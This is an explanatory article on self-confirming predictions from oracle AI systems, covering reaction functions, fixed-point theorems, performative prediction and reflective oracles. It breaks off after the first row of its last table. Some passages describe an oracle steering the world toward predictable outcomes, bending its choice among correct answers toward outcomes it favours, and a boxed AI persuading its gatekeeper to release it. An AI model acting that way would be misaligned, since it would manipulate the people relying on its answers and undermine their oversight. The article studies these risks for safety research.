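# Self-confirming predictions from oracle AI systems

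## Oracles, predictions and a world that reacts to them

Predictions about human affairs can change the outcomes they describe, because people hear them and act on them. Suppose a concert has just ended, an accident partly blocks the main road, and a navigation app shows everyone in the car park that a small country road is the fastest way home. The app is right before anyone sees the recommendation, but so many drivers then take the country road that it jams and is no longer the fastest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in its survey of research on such feedback.

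The same thing can happen with an oracle AI, a system that can act only by answering questions. Some AI safety researchers have proposed oracles as a safer design than systems that act on their own. But people act on an oracle's answers, so an answer can help cause the outcome it describes. If the designers ask only for accuracy, a question may then have no correct answer, or several. A correct answer may also describe a world very different from the one that would have existed if nobody had asked.

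### When a prediction counts as correct

Suppose that in the traffic case, the country road takes 20 minutes without the app. This is the *baseline*, the outcome that would have occurred without any prediction. The app then announces a travel time p, and the shorter the time, the more cars turn off the main road. The *reaction function* f takes the announced prediction and returns the expected outcome, so f(p) is the travel time that drivers can expect after the announcement. If the question is whether some event will happen, f(p) is the probability of that event.

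Suppose that when the app announces a travel time of p minutes, the road takes f(p) = 42 − p/2 minutes. If the app announces 20 minutes, the road takes 32. If it announces 40, the road takes 22, because the announcement attracts only a few drivers, who had not known that the road existed. If it announces 28, the road takes 28.

The prediction of 20 is *self-defeating*, because announcing it makes it wrong. The prediction of 28 is *self-confirming*, because it is correct once people know it. Self-confirming predictions, commonly called self-fulfilling prophecies, are the solutions of f(p) = p, or the fixed points of f. The *slope* of the reaction is how much the outcome moves when the announced prediction moves by one unit. In this example it is −1/2. For an eclipse it is zero, so the forecaster can ignore how people react. The slope can also be positive. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and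 Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that prominently displays videos its model predicts a visitor will like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch them.

"p is true" and "p is true even once p is known" are therefore different claims. In the traffic example, 20 satisfies the first and 28 only the second. Arriving at 28 requires knowing about the drivers as well as the road. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew much the same distinction in 1954 between private predictions, which have no causal power, and public ones, which can alter the course of events. When a prediction is public, people can check only the second claim against events, because the outcome comes after the announcement and the baseline never happens.

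Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, writes the baseline as the reaction to an empty answer, not as the value of f at a particular number. This lets the baseline be expressed in the same notation. The empty answer can be read as the oracle declining to answer, although that reading is slightly loose because a refusal might itself alarm the person who asked.

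A self-defeating prediction is not always a failure. Hospitals use models that warn of danger to patients in intensive care, and companies use models that flag customers who are about to leave. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that such models are meant to prompt action that lowers the predicted risk. A warning that leads doctors to save a patient has served its purpose, even though the prediction was in one sense wrong.

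### Why oracles looked safer

The name "Oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They started from the premise that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to motives that might be flawed, and that this problem had proved harder to solve in general than expected. An oracle, which only answers questions, looked like a narrower problem. They judged that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

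A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasons in more detail. Confinement blocks the many physical escape routes open to a system with access to a factory, and developers can add further checks, such as testing a random sample of the answers. There is also an argument from agreement, which I think is the most interesting reason.

Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers questions accurately. An oracle should be far simpler to specify, since nobody has to write down a full set of human values.

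The argument assumes that each question has only one accurate answer. Heitzig describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money and effort go into the company. Suppose that a forecast of 10% would make the true probability 10%, and a forecast of 90% would make it 90%. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the oracle should give. The founder would much prefer 90%, while a competitor might prefer 10%. Choosing between them therefore raises the disagreement about values that the oracle design seemed to avoid.

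Early writers on oracles knew that answers influence people. They mainly feared social engineering, in which the system persuades its keepers to give it power. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites experiments in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded in three of five attempts. These were only a few informal games between humans, so they show at most that such persuasion is possible. Developers could slow it down by restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", but the content of the answers could still push people in one direction or another.

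Social engineering of this sort requires a system with some aim beyond answering the question, such as escaping, but self-confirming predictions require much less. Suppose that the designers reward the oracle only for accuracy, and that its *world model*, its internal account of how things work, includes the people who will read its answer. To answer the founder's question, the oracle can take each candidate answer p and estimate what the founder and her investors would do after reading it, and how likely success would then be, which is f(p). It then reports a p that equals f(p). This procedure never ranks one outcome above another, but the report still affects whether the startup gets funded.

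A program that extrapolates from past traffic counts has no model of its readers, so it cannot search for predictions that will remain accurate after people read them. Its forecasts may still change the traffic, but the program doesn't account for that effect. A predictor that models its readers can predict well in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting predictions to the world as it currently is, and steering means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict.

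Heitzig sees no need to eliminate an oracle's influence, because people consult an oracle to inform what they do, and an answer that influenced nobody would be of little use to them. He worries instead about the system's discretion. When several answers would all be correct once announced, the system needs some rule for choosing among them, and a capable system could bend that rule towards outcomes it favours. He raises this concern about a current proposal, the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would also make predictions and take no other action.

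### Morgenstern, Merton and Popper

The puzzle is older than AI. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would change the outcome and invalidate the forecast. He thought that this set social events apart from natural ones. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king of Greek myth who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. The effect was awkward for Popper's philosophy of science, and *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the resulting inconsistencies. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern's claim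 of impossibility by proving that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome depends continuously on the prediction.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) illustrated it with a fictitious bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton observed that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. He mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

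Merton's definition is narrower than f(p) = p. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In the notation above, the bank's baseline probability of failure is close to 0, the rumoured probability is 1, and f(1) is close to 1. Merton thus requires a fixed point that differs from the baseline. The equation f(p) = p only requires that the prediction be correct after people have heard it, so it also holds trivially for the forecast of the comet's return, which would have been correct even if nobody had heard it.

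The word "false" is a problem even within sociology. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, whereupon the crowd fights back. It is hard to say what it would mean for the crowd to have been peaceable beforehand, and so for the belief to have been false. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", and asks whether a different belief would have produced a different reality, in this case whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had shown restraint. He adds a condition, which he finds implicit in Merton, that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief helped to cause the outcome. This excludes conventions such as keeping left on British roads, since drivers know that they do so because everyone else does. The equation f(p) = p has no such condition,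 so a forecast that British drivers will keep left tomorrow satisfies it.

Merton thought that people could stop a self-fulfilling prophecy by abandoning the original false belief, hard as that might be. This remedy may not work for an oracle's self-confirming answer, because the answer is correct by the time anyone can test it and there may be no false belief to abandon. A good track record does not help much either. Merton complained that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) finds a statistical version of this problem, in which a predictor can shape outcomes so that they look exactly like draws from its own forecasts. An observer who sees only the data might conclude that the predictor is very good and has no influence on outcomes.

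### The same feedback in machine learning

The standard theory in statistics and machine learning long assumed that the process generating the data stays the same whatever a model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2020, in the paper that founded the study of *performative prediction*. The adjective comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose posthumous 1962 book applied it to utterances that perform an action rather than describe something, such as "I apologise".

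This literature uses a *distribution map* instead of a reaction function. The map takes a whole predictive model and returns the distribution of data that arises once somebody deploys it. It covers more than f does. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that uses a model to predict which customers will default. Customers with a high predicted risk may get higher interest rates, which makes default more likely, so the outcome reacts to the prediction as it does in the founder's case. But customers may also change their payment habits to lower their predicted risk, which changes the inputs to the prediction. An oracle that gives one public answer to one question is closer to the simpler setting in which only outcomes react.

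Perdomo returns to Morgenstern's question in that simpler setting and proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find predictions that stay calibrated however the outcomes respond, even if the response jumps abruptly. (Calibrated means that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, for example.) The outcomes must lie within a bounded range, and the predictor may need to randomise its forecasts. This is a strong reply to the claim that valid social forecasts are impossible, but it gives less reason to use the forecasts, because Perdomo also constructs a case in which the predictions pass every such test of validity and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

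## When there is no correct prediction, exactly one, or several

The shape of the reaction function determines how many self-confirming answers a question has. Suppose a donor can give a charity anything from £0 to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give, and he then changes the amount in response to the prediction.

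Suppose he is stingy and gives £1 less than the charity predicts. If the charity predicts £1,000,000, he gives £999,999. Only a prediction of £0 is correct, because he cannot give less than nothing. Now suppose he is generous and gives £1 more than the charity predicts, up to his maximum of £2,000,000. Every prediction below that maximum is too low, so only £2,000,000 is correct. The size of the adjustment makes no difference. If he added a penny or £100 instead, £2,000,000 would still be the only correct prediction.

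The generous donor might also dislike greed. He still adds £1 to any prediction up to £1,999,999, but he gives nothing if the charity predicts more. No prediction is then correct, because those up to £1,999,999 are £1 too low and anything higher brings in £0. The stingy donor might similarly reward modesty. He still subtracts £1 from any prediction of £1 or more, but he gives the full £2,000,000 if the charity predicts less than £1. Predictions of £1 or more are then £1 too high, and those below £1 are too low by more than £1,999,999. Even an oracle that knew everything about either donor could not make an accurate prediction.

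### Why a continuous reaction has a correct answer

The last two donors differ from the first two because their reactions contain a jump. A reaction function is continuous if small enough changes in the prediction produce only small changes in the outcome, so its graph has no breaks. If the function is continuous and the outcome must lie within a fixed range, at least one correct prediction exists.

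Take an outcome between 0 and 1, such as a probability, and let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the prediction. If the prediction is 0, the outcome cannot be lower, so g(0) ≥ 0. If the prediction is 1, the outcome cannot be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0. If f is continuous, g is too, so by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p. At that p, f(p) = p and the prediction is correct. On a graph, f starts on or above the diagonal line y = p and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the line.

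The fixed range matters because, if the generous donor had unlimited money, they could add £1 to every prediction. This reaction would be continuous, but no prediction would be correct.

The argument does not need f to be continuous, only to have no downward jumps. A curve that starts above the diagonal can get below it without touching it only by jumping down, as both quirky donors' gifts do. The generous donor's gift falls from £2,000,000 to nothing just above a prediction of £1,999,999, and the stingy donor's gift falls from £2,000,000 to nothing when the prediction reaches £1. An upward jump does not rule out a correct prediction. Suppose that depositors panic once the forecast chance of a bank run passes 50%, so that f jumps from 10% to 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both correct. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which Heitzig applies to oracles that answer with a set of values, also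 does not require continuity. It requires instead that a higher prediction never lowers the outcome.

Questions with more than two possible outcomes need a stronger theorem. In an election with three candidates, a prediction consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, and the possible predictions form a triangle. The argument about crossing a line no longer works there, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does. It states that any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The theorem can fail for sets that are not convex, such as a ring, where a quarter turn moves every point.) Probability predictions over any finite list of outcomes form a closed, bounded and convex set. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and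 colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a continuous reaction therefore always allows at least one correct prediction.

Both 1954 replies to Morgenstern rely on Brouwer's theorem. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, applied it to the market for a commodity with a bounded price, where a published price forecast affects suppliers' expectations and, through them, the price. Simon considered elections, in which a poll may draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect). The theorem covers both effects because it does not restrict which way people react.

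One criticism of Simon's proof is that it treats votes as a continuous quantity when they come in whole numbers. This seems a minor problem for a forecast of the expected vote share, because the expected share varies continuously with the forecast as long as each voter's chance of turning out does.

### Existing and being known

The 1954 theorems establish only that a correct prediction exists. Perdomo notes that neither paper addressed how to find one efficiently. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that this gap is serious because the forecaster in the commodity model has to know the whole reaction function. That requires knowing every equation of the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. If suppliers believe it only partly, the price responds differently and the correct forecast is a different number. The correct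 forecast might therefore exist without any forecaster ever learning it.

Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to agricultural prices. If the public forecast is perfect and the market is stable, the price swings by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles. If the forecast is imperfect, the price never reaches equilibrium. Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are those of private prediction, meaning the ordinary work of understanding the system. This holds only if the system includes the public's response to forecasts, which may be the hardest part to learn.

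In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied whether correct public predictions exist in a richer economic model, a general model of exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Contrarians and coin flips

A yes/no prediction can only jump from one answer to the other, so there may be no correct one. Suppose someone asks an oracle whether Anna will come to a party, and Anna reads the answer and does the opposite. She stays at home if the oracle answers "yes" and comes if it answers "no", so neither answer is correct, however well the oracle models Anna.

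The designers could allow the oracle to answer with a probability. If Anna reacts to a forecast p by coming with probability 1 − p, then a forecast of 50% is correct, because it makes her exactly 50% likely to come. But this depends on her reaction varying continuously with the forecast. If she instead always comes when the forecast is below 50% and never comes when it is 50% or more, her probability of coming drops from 1 to 0 at 50%, and no forecast is correct.

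Another repair is to make the oracle's answer random. If it flips a fair coin to choose between "yes" and "no", it answers "yes" half the time, and a perfectly contrarian Anna comes to the party half the time. The two frequencies match, although every answer is wrong.

Theoretical computer science has a precise version of this idea, in which an "oracle" is a hypothetical device that a program can consult while it runs, not an AI system. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a device O that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult O. A question consists of a program M, which returns either 0 or 1, and a threshold q. O must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than q, and 0 if that probability is less than q. If the probability is exactly q, O may answer at random.

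A program M can ask O whether M itself is more likely than not to return 1, and then return the opposite of O's answer. This is a version of the liar paradox. If O always answered 1, M would always return 0, and the rules would require O to answer 0. Always answering 0 fails in the same way, with the values swapped. Answering randomly with unequal probabilities also fails. If O answered 1 with probability 0.7, M would return 1 with probability 0.3, which is below one half, so the rules would require O to answer 0 every time. O must therefore answer 1 with probability one half. M then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the rules permit a random answer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that this holds for every reflective oracle.

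Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is a device that obeys these rules for all such programs at once. Engineers could not simply build one, but *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that some such devices are limit computable, which means that a program can produce a sequence of approximations that converge to the device's answers.

The construction was meant for game theory. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's definite choice, at least one would want to change. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that players who consult a reflective oracle end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and that the oracle's coin flips supply the randomness. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*,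 Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build idealised agents whose predictions of one another are consistent, even though each agent is predicting what the others predict.

Perdomo's randomised predictors resemble the coin flip more than the correct probability, and they stay calibrated even when outcomes jump. His method runs a forecasting algorithm for n rounds of announcements and outcomes, which produces n predictors. It then picks one of them at random for each new case. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

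The version of Anna who switches at 50% shows the limits of this guarantee. Suppose a predictor announces 49% half the time and 51% half the time. She comes every time she reads 49% and never when she reads 51%, so she comes to half of the parties, which matches the average forecast of 50%. Perdomo obtains explicit guarantees for tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests treat 49% and 51% almost alike. But someone who looked only at the 49% forecasts would find that Anna came every time. Randomising makes the forecasts accurate on average, but a person who needs to know about one party still gets a number that is badly wrong.

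### When exactly one answer is correct

Continuity guarantees at least one correct prediction but allows many. A condition due to the mathematician Stefan Banach guarantees exactly one. It requires a constant L, smaller than 1, such that changing the prediction by any amount changes the outcome by at most L times that amount. For a smooth reaction on a closed range, this means the slope is strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere. If two different predictions p and q were both correct, the outcomes f(p) and f(q) would be exactly as far apart as p and q. The condition requires the outcomes to be closer together than that, so two predictions cannot both be correct. The traffic example has a slope of −1/2, so it meets the condition, and 28 minutes is its only correct prediction.

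When Banach's condition holds, the forecaster can also find the correct prediction by announcing any initial prediction, seeing what outcome follows, announcing that outcome as the next prediction, and repeating. Each round multiplies the distance from the correct prediction by at most L, so the predictions converge to it. In the traffic example, announcing 20 minutes leads to 32, then 26, then 29, then 27.5, and so on towards 28.

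This kind of repeated correction lay behind much of the early pessimism about social forecasting. If a forecaster adjusts a prediction to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted prediction and falsifies it too, and so on. The philosopher Roger Buck argued in 1963 that a correct public prediction is possible provided that the sequence of corrections converges. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that Buck had misunderstood their theorem, though they granted that the mistake was tempting. The version of Anna who comes with probability 1 − p shows why the corrections need not converge. If the oracle first announces 30%, she comes with probability 70%. If it then announces 70%, the probability becomes 30%, and the corrections alternate between these two numbers forever. Yet 50% is a correct prediction, and an oracle that knows her reaction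 function can find it directly by solving p = 1 − p.

Anna's slope is −1, so she just fails Banach's condition, yet she has only one correct answer. When there is a single number to predict, a slope below 1 rules out a second correct answer, however negative the slope is, because f(p) − p decreases as p rises and can equal zero only once. Banach's condition also requires the slope to stay above −1, which makes repeated correction converge.

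*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two simple reaction functions that illustrate these conditions. One models drift towards the forecast with f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b, where b is the baseline probability and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the forecast's influence. The slope is α, so when α is below 1 there is exactly one correct forecast, and solving f(p) = p shows that it is b. When α equals 1, every forecast is correct.

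The other function models an election in which a forecast of near-certain victory leads the favourite's supporters to stay at home. The more extreme the forecast, the closer the true probability moves to 50%. For a candidate whose baseline chance is 90%, the function is f(p) = 0.9 − 1.6(p − 0.5)². Announcing 90% would lower the chance to about 64%, and announcing 64% would leave it at about 87%. The only correct forecast is about 78%. The slope is above 1 for forecasts below about 19%, so neither Banach's condition nor the weaker one holds across the whole range. Each condition is sufficient for a unique correct forecast, but this example shows that neither is necessary.

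The sign of the slope often depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, and depositors deciding whether to withdraw are trackers. He models large groups of people who revise their expectations after each forecasting error. If the group contains a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was possible. The forecaster's main difficulty is then getting people to believe the forecast. Hermits lower the slope of f and trackers raise it, and there can be several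 correct predictions only if f somewhere rises at least as fast as the prediction.

### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several correct answers. A newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast of p is

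f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The part after the minus sign is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. If the newspaper announces a forecast between 10% and 60%, a run is less likely than forecast, and if it announces one between 60% and 90%, a run is more likely than forecast.

The slope at each correct answer is 1 minus 1.5 times the product of its signed distances from the other two. At 10% the distances are −0.5 and −0.8, so the slope is 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. At 60% they are 0.5 and −0.3, so the slope is 1 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 1.225. At 90% they are 0.8 and 0.3, so the slope is 1 − 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.64.

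Suppose now that the newspaper covers many similar banks, observes how often runs follow a given forecast, and publishes that frequency as its next forecast. Close to a correct answer, each correction multiplies the remaining error by roughly the slope. An error of one percentage point near 10% shrinks to about 0.4 points and then to about 0.16. Near 90% it shrinks to 0.64 points and then to about 0.41. Near 60% it grows to about 1.2 points and then to about 1.5. Only a newspaper that started at exactly 60% would stay there. Starting five points to either side gives these forecasts:

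| Number of corrections | Starting from 55% | Starting from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 66.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

The first forecast therefore determines whether the newspaper ends up correctly forecasting that bank runs are rare or that they are common, even if the banks' finances are the same in both cases.

The forecast of 60% is unstable but accurate. An oracle that solved f(p) = p directly, without going through a series of published corrections, could announce 60%, and 60% of such banks would then suffer a run. A small mistake in the announcement also leaves a smaller gap between the forecast and the resulting probability near 60% than near the other two answers. A forecast of 61% produces a probability of about 61.2%, while a forecast of 11% produces about 10.4%. Checking the accuracy of individual forecasts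 would therefore not reveal that the 60% answer is unstable. Which of the three answers earns the best accuracy score depends on the scoring rule.

Any continuous f with slopes below 1 at two correct answers has another correct answer between them, like the unstable one here. Such an f lies below the diagonal just above the lower answer and above the diagonal just below the higher one, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere in between. Heitzig's startup has the same structure. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true, and Heitzig adds that 80% would too, "but only precariously". If the investors' reaction changes continuously with the forecast, there must be such an answer between 10% and 90%. It disappears only if their reaction jumps from below the diagonal to above it, for instance because they all withdraw their money when the forecast falls below some threshold.

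## Why a correct prediction can lie arbitrarily far from what would otherwise have happened

The condition for a correct prediction, f(p) = p, depends only on how people would react to each number the oracle could announce, not on what they would have done if it had announced nothing.

The donor who gives £1 less than the charity predicts had written a cheque for £1,000,000, but the only correct prediction is £0. It would still be £0 if he had written the cheque for £50 or £1,900,000, because he discards the cheque in every case and bases his donation on the prediction.

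A smoother reaction shows the same thing more generally. Suppose that

f(p) = p + e(t − p),

where t is some target amount and e is a small positive number. The donor gives what the charity predicts, adjusted by a small fraction of the distance to t. The prediction is correct only if e(t − p) = 0, which means p = t. The baseline does not come into it.

For example, suppose the baseline is £1,000,000, t = £0 and e = 0.001. If the charity announces the baseline, the donor gives £999,000, so the prediction is wrong by only £1,000. Yet the only exactly correct prediction is £0. If t were £2,000,000, the donor would give £1,001,000 after the same announcement, and the only correct prediction would be £2,000,000. These two donors give almost the same amount when the charity predicts £1,000,000, but their correct predictions are £2,000,000 apart. Reducing e to 0.000001 shrinks the baseline's error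 to £1 but doesn't change either correct prediction.

Only the range of possible outcomes limits how far a correct prediction can lie from what would otherwise have happened. If the donor were also a regulator who could fine the charity, t could be negative.

An oracle that corrected itself repeatedly would approach £0 slowly. It would announce £1,000,000, then £999,000, then £998,001, and it would need 693 corrections to halve its first prediction. Its error would fall at every step, so anyone monitoring its accuracy would see a good forecaster improving while the gifts shrank.

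The model of drift towards a forecast, f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b, has the same form. Its target is the baseline b only because people in the model fall back on the baseline to the extent that they ignore the forecast. Other targets are mathematically just as possible. Oesterheld and colleagues use a reaction of this form in one of their proofs, where the target can be any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

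### Distance, harm and unpredictability

A correct prediction can be "arbitrarily bad" because it is far from what would otherwise have happened, because it harms people, or because the outcome varies so much that the prediction is usually wrong by a lot. Each of these problems can occur without the others.

An outcome far from the baseline may be welcome. The donor with a target of £2,000,000 gives twice what he had planned, which benefits the charity. A bank failure, on the other hand, can be a disaster even if it would have happened without the forecast.

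Accurate predictions can cause harm because accuracy doesn't measure how good an outcome is. In the newspaper example, forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run are equally correct, although depositors would much prefer the first. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable, which may not make it better.

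Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless use self-confirming predictions as their standard of honesty. If the true probability could be much higher or lower than the announced one, a reader could conclude nothing useful from the announcement. But they accept that people might care about more than honesty, especially with a superhuman oracle. They write that such a system would ideally not reason about how to influence the world at all. Failing that, it should choose good self-confirming predictions over bad ones, if good ones exist. In the case of the donor whose target is £0, the only correct answer is the charity's worst outcome, so even an oracle designed to help the charity could do so only by giving a wrong answer.

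When the outcome is unpredictable, a self-confirming prediction can be far from it, because f(p) is only the expected outcome. Suppose a donor hears a prediction of £1,000,000, tosses a coin, and gives either nothing or £2,000,000. His expected gift is £1,000,000, so the prediction satisfies f(p) = p and may also equal the baseline, but it is wrong by £1,000,000 every time. At any self-confirming prediction, the average squared error equals the variance of the outcome, and the condition f(p) = p does not limit that variance. The charity could partly protect itself by asking for the probability of each possible gift. It would learn from a correct answer that the two gifts are equally likely, but not which one it would receive.

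### Would it help to allow small errors?

In the first example, the oracle has to move its prediction from £1,000,000 to £0 to eliminate an error of 0.1%. Such a large change seems ridiculous for so small a gain in precision, and an obvious remedy is to accept answers that are roughly right.

Suppose the designers accept any prediction within £1 of the resulting gift. For the donor who subtracts £1, every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 passes. The average of these predictions is £1,000,000, which matches the baseline only by coincidence. If he had first written a cheque for £50, the same predictions would pass, and their average would still be £1,000,000.

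The example works even without the coincidence if the donor behaves slightly differently. Suppose he gives £1 less than the prediction if it is between £300,000 and £400,000, and £2 less otherwise, with a minimum of £0. Then only predictions between £300,000 and £400,000 pass, apart from those of £1 or less, whatever he had originally planned to give.

For the reaction f(p) = p + e(t − p), the error is e times the distance between the prediction p and the target t. With a tolerance of T, every prediction within T/e of the target is therefore acceptable. If t = £0 and e = 0.001, a tolerance of £1,000 allows predictions up to £1,000,000, which only just includes the baseline. A tolerance of £100 allows predictions up to £100,000, which excludes the baseline.

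So tolerance does not restore a link to the baseline, but it does allow the oracle to report the baseline whenever announcing it shifts the outcome by no more than the tolerance. For example, if this donor would respond to a prediction of £1,000,000 by giving £999,000, an oracle that has to be exactly right cannot report £1,000,000, but one with a tolerance of £1,000 can. The designers would probably be glad to get this answer, because the charity would receive almost as much as it expected.

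Nothing makes the oracle choose an acceptable answer near the baseline. A prediction of £0 is also within the tolerance and has a smaller error, so an oracle that still prefers smaller errors will move towards £0. An oracle that is indifferent between acceptable answers needs some other way to choose, which brings back Heitzig's worry about discretion. The designers could instruct it to report the acceptable answer closest to the baseline. The instruction, rather than the tolerance, would then link the prediction to the baseline, and the oracle would have to estimate the baseline as well.

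Computer scientists draw a closely related distinction between two ways of approximating a fixed point of a function F, meaning a point where F(x) = x. In *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008), a point x is a weak approximation if F(x) is close to x, and a strong approximation if x is close to a fixed point. For the donor with a target of £0, a prediction of £1,000,000 is a good weak approximation but a very poor strong one.

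The difference matters for any oracle that finds its answers by numerical search. Yannakakis describes a method by Herbert Scarf that divides the space of possible answers into tiny cells and moves from one cell to the next until it reaches one in which every point is almost fixed. This cell may be far from all the actual fixed points. An oracle that searched this way would stop wherever the path ended, and the baseline would not affect its answer unless someone built it into the search.

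Tightening the tolerance eventually brings the answer close to a correct one, but the tolerance may have to be extremely small. *Strong Approximate Consensus Halving and the Borsuk-Ulam Theorem (2021)* cites a result about approximate Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount if only that player changes strategy. Such an equilibrium may be far from every exact one unless that small amount is "inverse doubly exponentially small" in the size of the game. For size n, one such quantity is 1/2^(2^n), which has about 300 zeros after the decimal point when n = 10. This is a worst case, and it can't occur if there is a limit on how strongly people react.

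### How far away the correct answer can be

If announcing the baseline shifts the outcome by d, and the slope of the reaction never exceeds some L below 1, then the correct prediction lies within d/(1 − L) of the baseline.

Suppose an oracle announces a company's baseline profit and the actual profit turns out to be £d higher. To be correct, the oracle has to raise its prediction. Each extra £1 of predicted profit raises the actual profit by at most £L, so it narrows the gap between them by at least £(1 − L). The gap started at £d, so it closes by the time the prediction has risen by £d/(1 − L). The same reasoning applies in reverse if the actual profit is lower.

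Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers probability forecasts over any number of outcomes and starts from any prediction p. Let p* be the correct prediction. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. Since p* equals f(p*), the second of these distances is at most L times the distance from p to p*. Rearranging gives

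|p − p*| ≤ |p − f(p)| / (1 − L).

If p is the baseline, the numerator equals d. In this version, L must limit the size of the reaction in every direction, as in Banach's condition.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) ran an experiment with fictional companies, setting each company's profit at 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A company with a baseline of 6 therefore makes 4.2 + 0.6p, where p is the prediction. If the oracle announces 6, the company makes 7.8.

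Only the figure of 7.8 comes from the paper, and the rest is simple arithmetic. With d = 1.8 and L = 0.6, the correct prediction can be at most 1.8/0.4 = 4.5 away from the baseline. Solving p = 4.2 + 0.6p gives p = 10.5, which is exactly 4.5 above the baseline of 6. The correct prediction reaches the limit because the slope is 0.6 everywhere. If the slope were lower for some predictions between 6 and 10.5, the correct prediction would be closer to 6.

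Even this moderate reaction makes the correct prediction 75% higher than the baseline for every company with a positive baseline. The correct prediction depends on the baseline here only because Armstrong and O'Rorke included the baseline in the reaction function. If the function used 40% of the baseline instead of 70%, the correct prediction would equal the baseline.

The limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. Every row of the table has a baseline of 6 and a profit of 7.8 after announcing that baseline, and the rows differ only in how closely profit follows the prediction. These reactions are hypothetical except in the row for a slope of 0.6.

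| Slope of the reaction | Only correct prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 |
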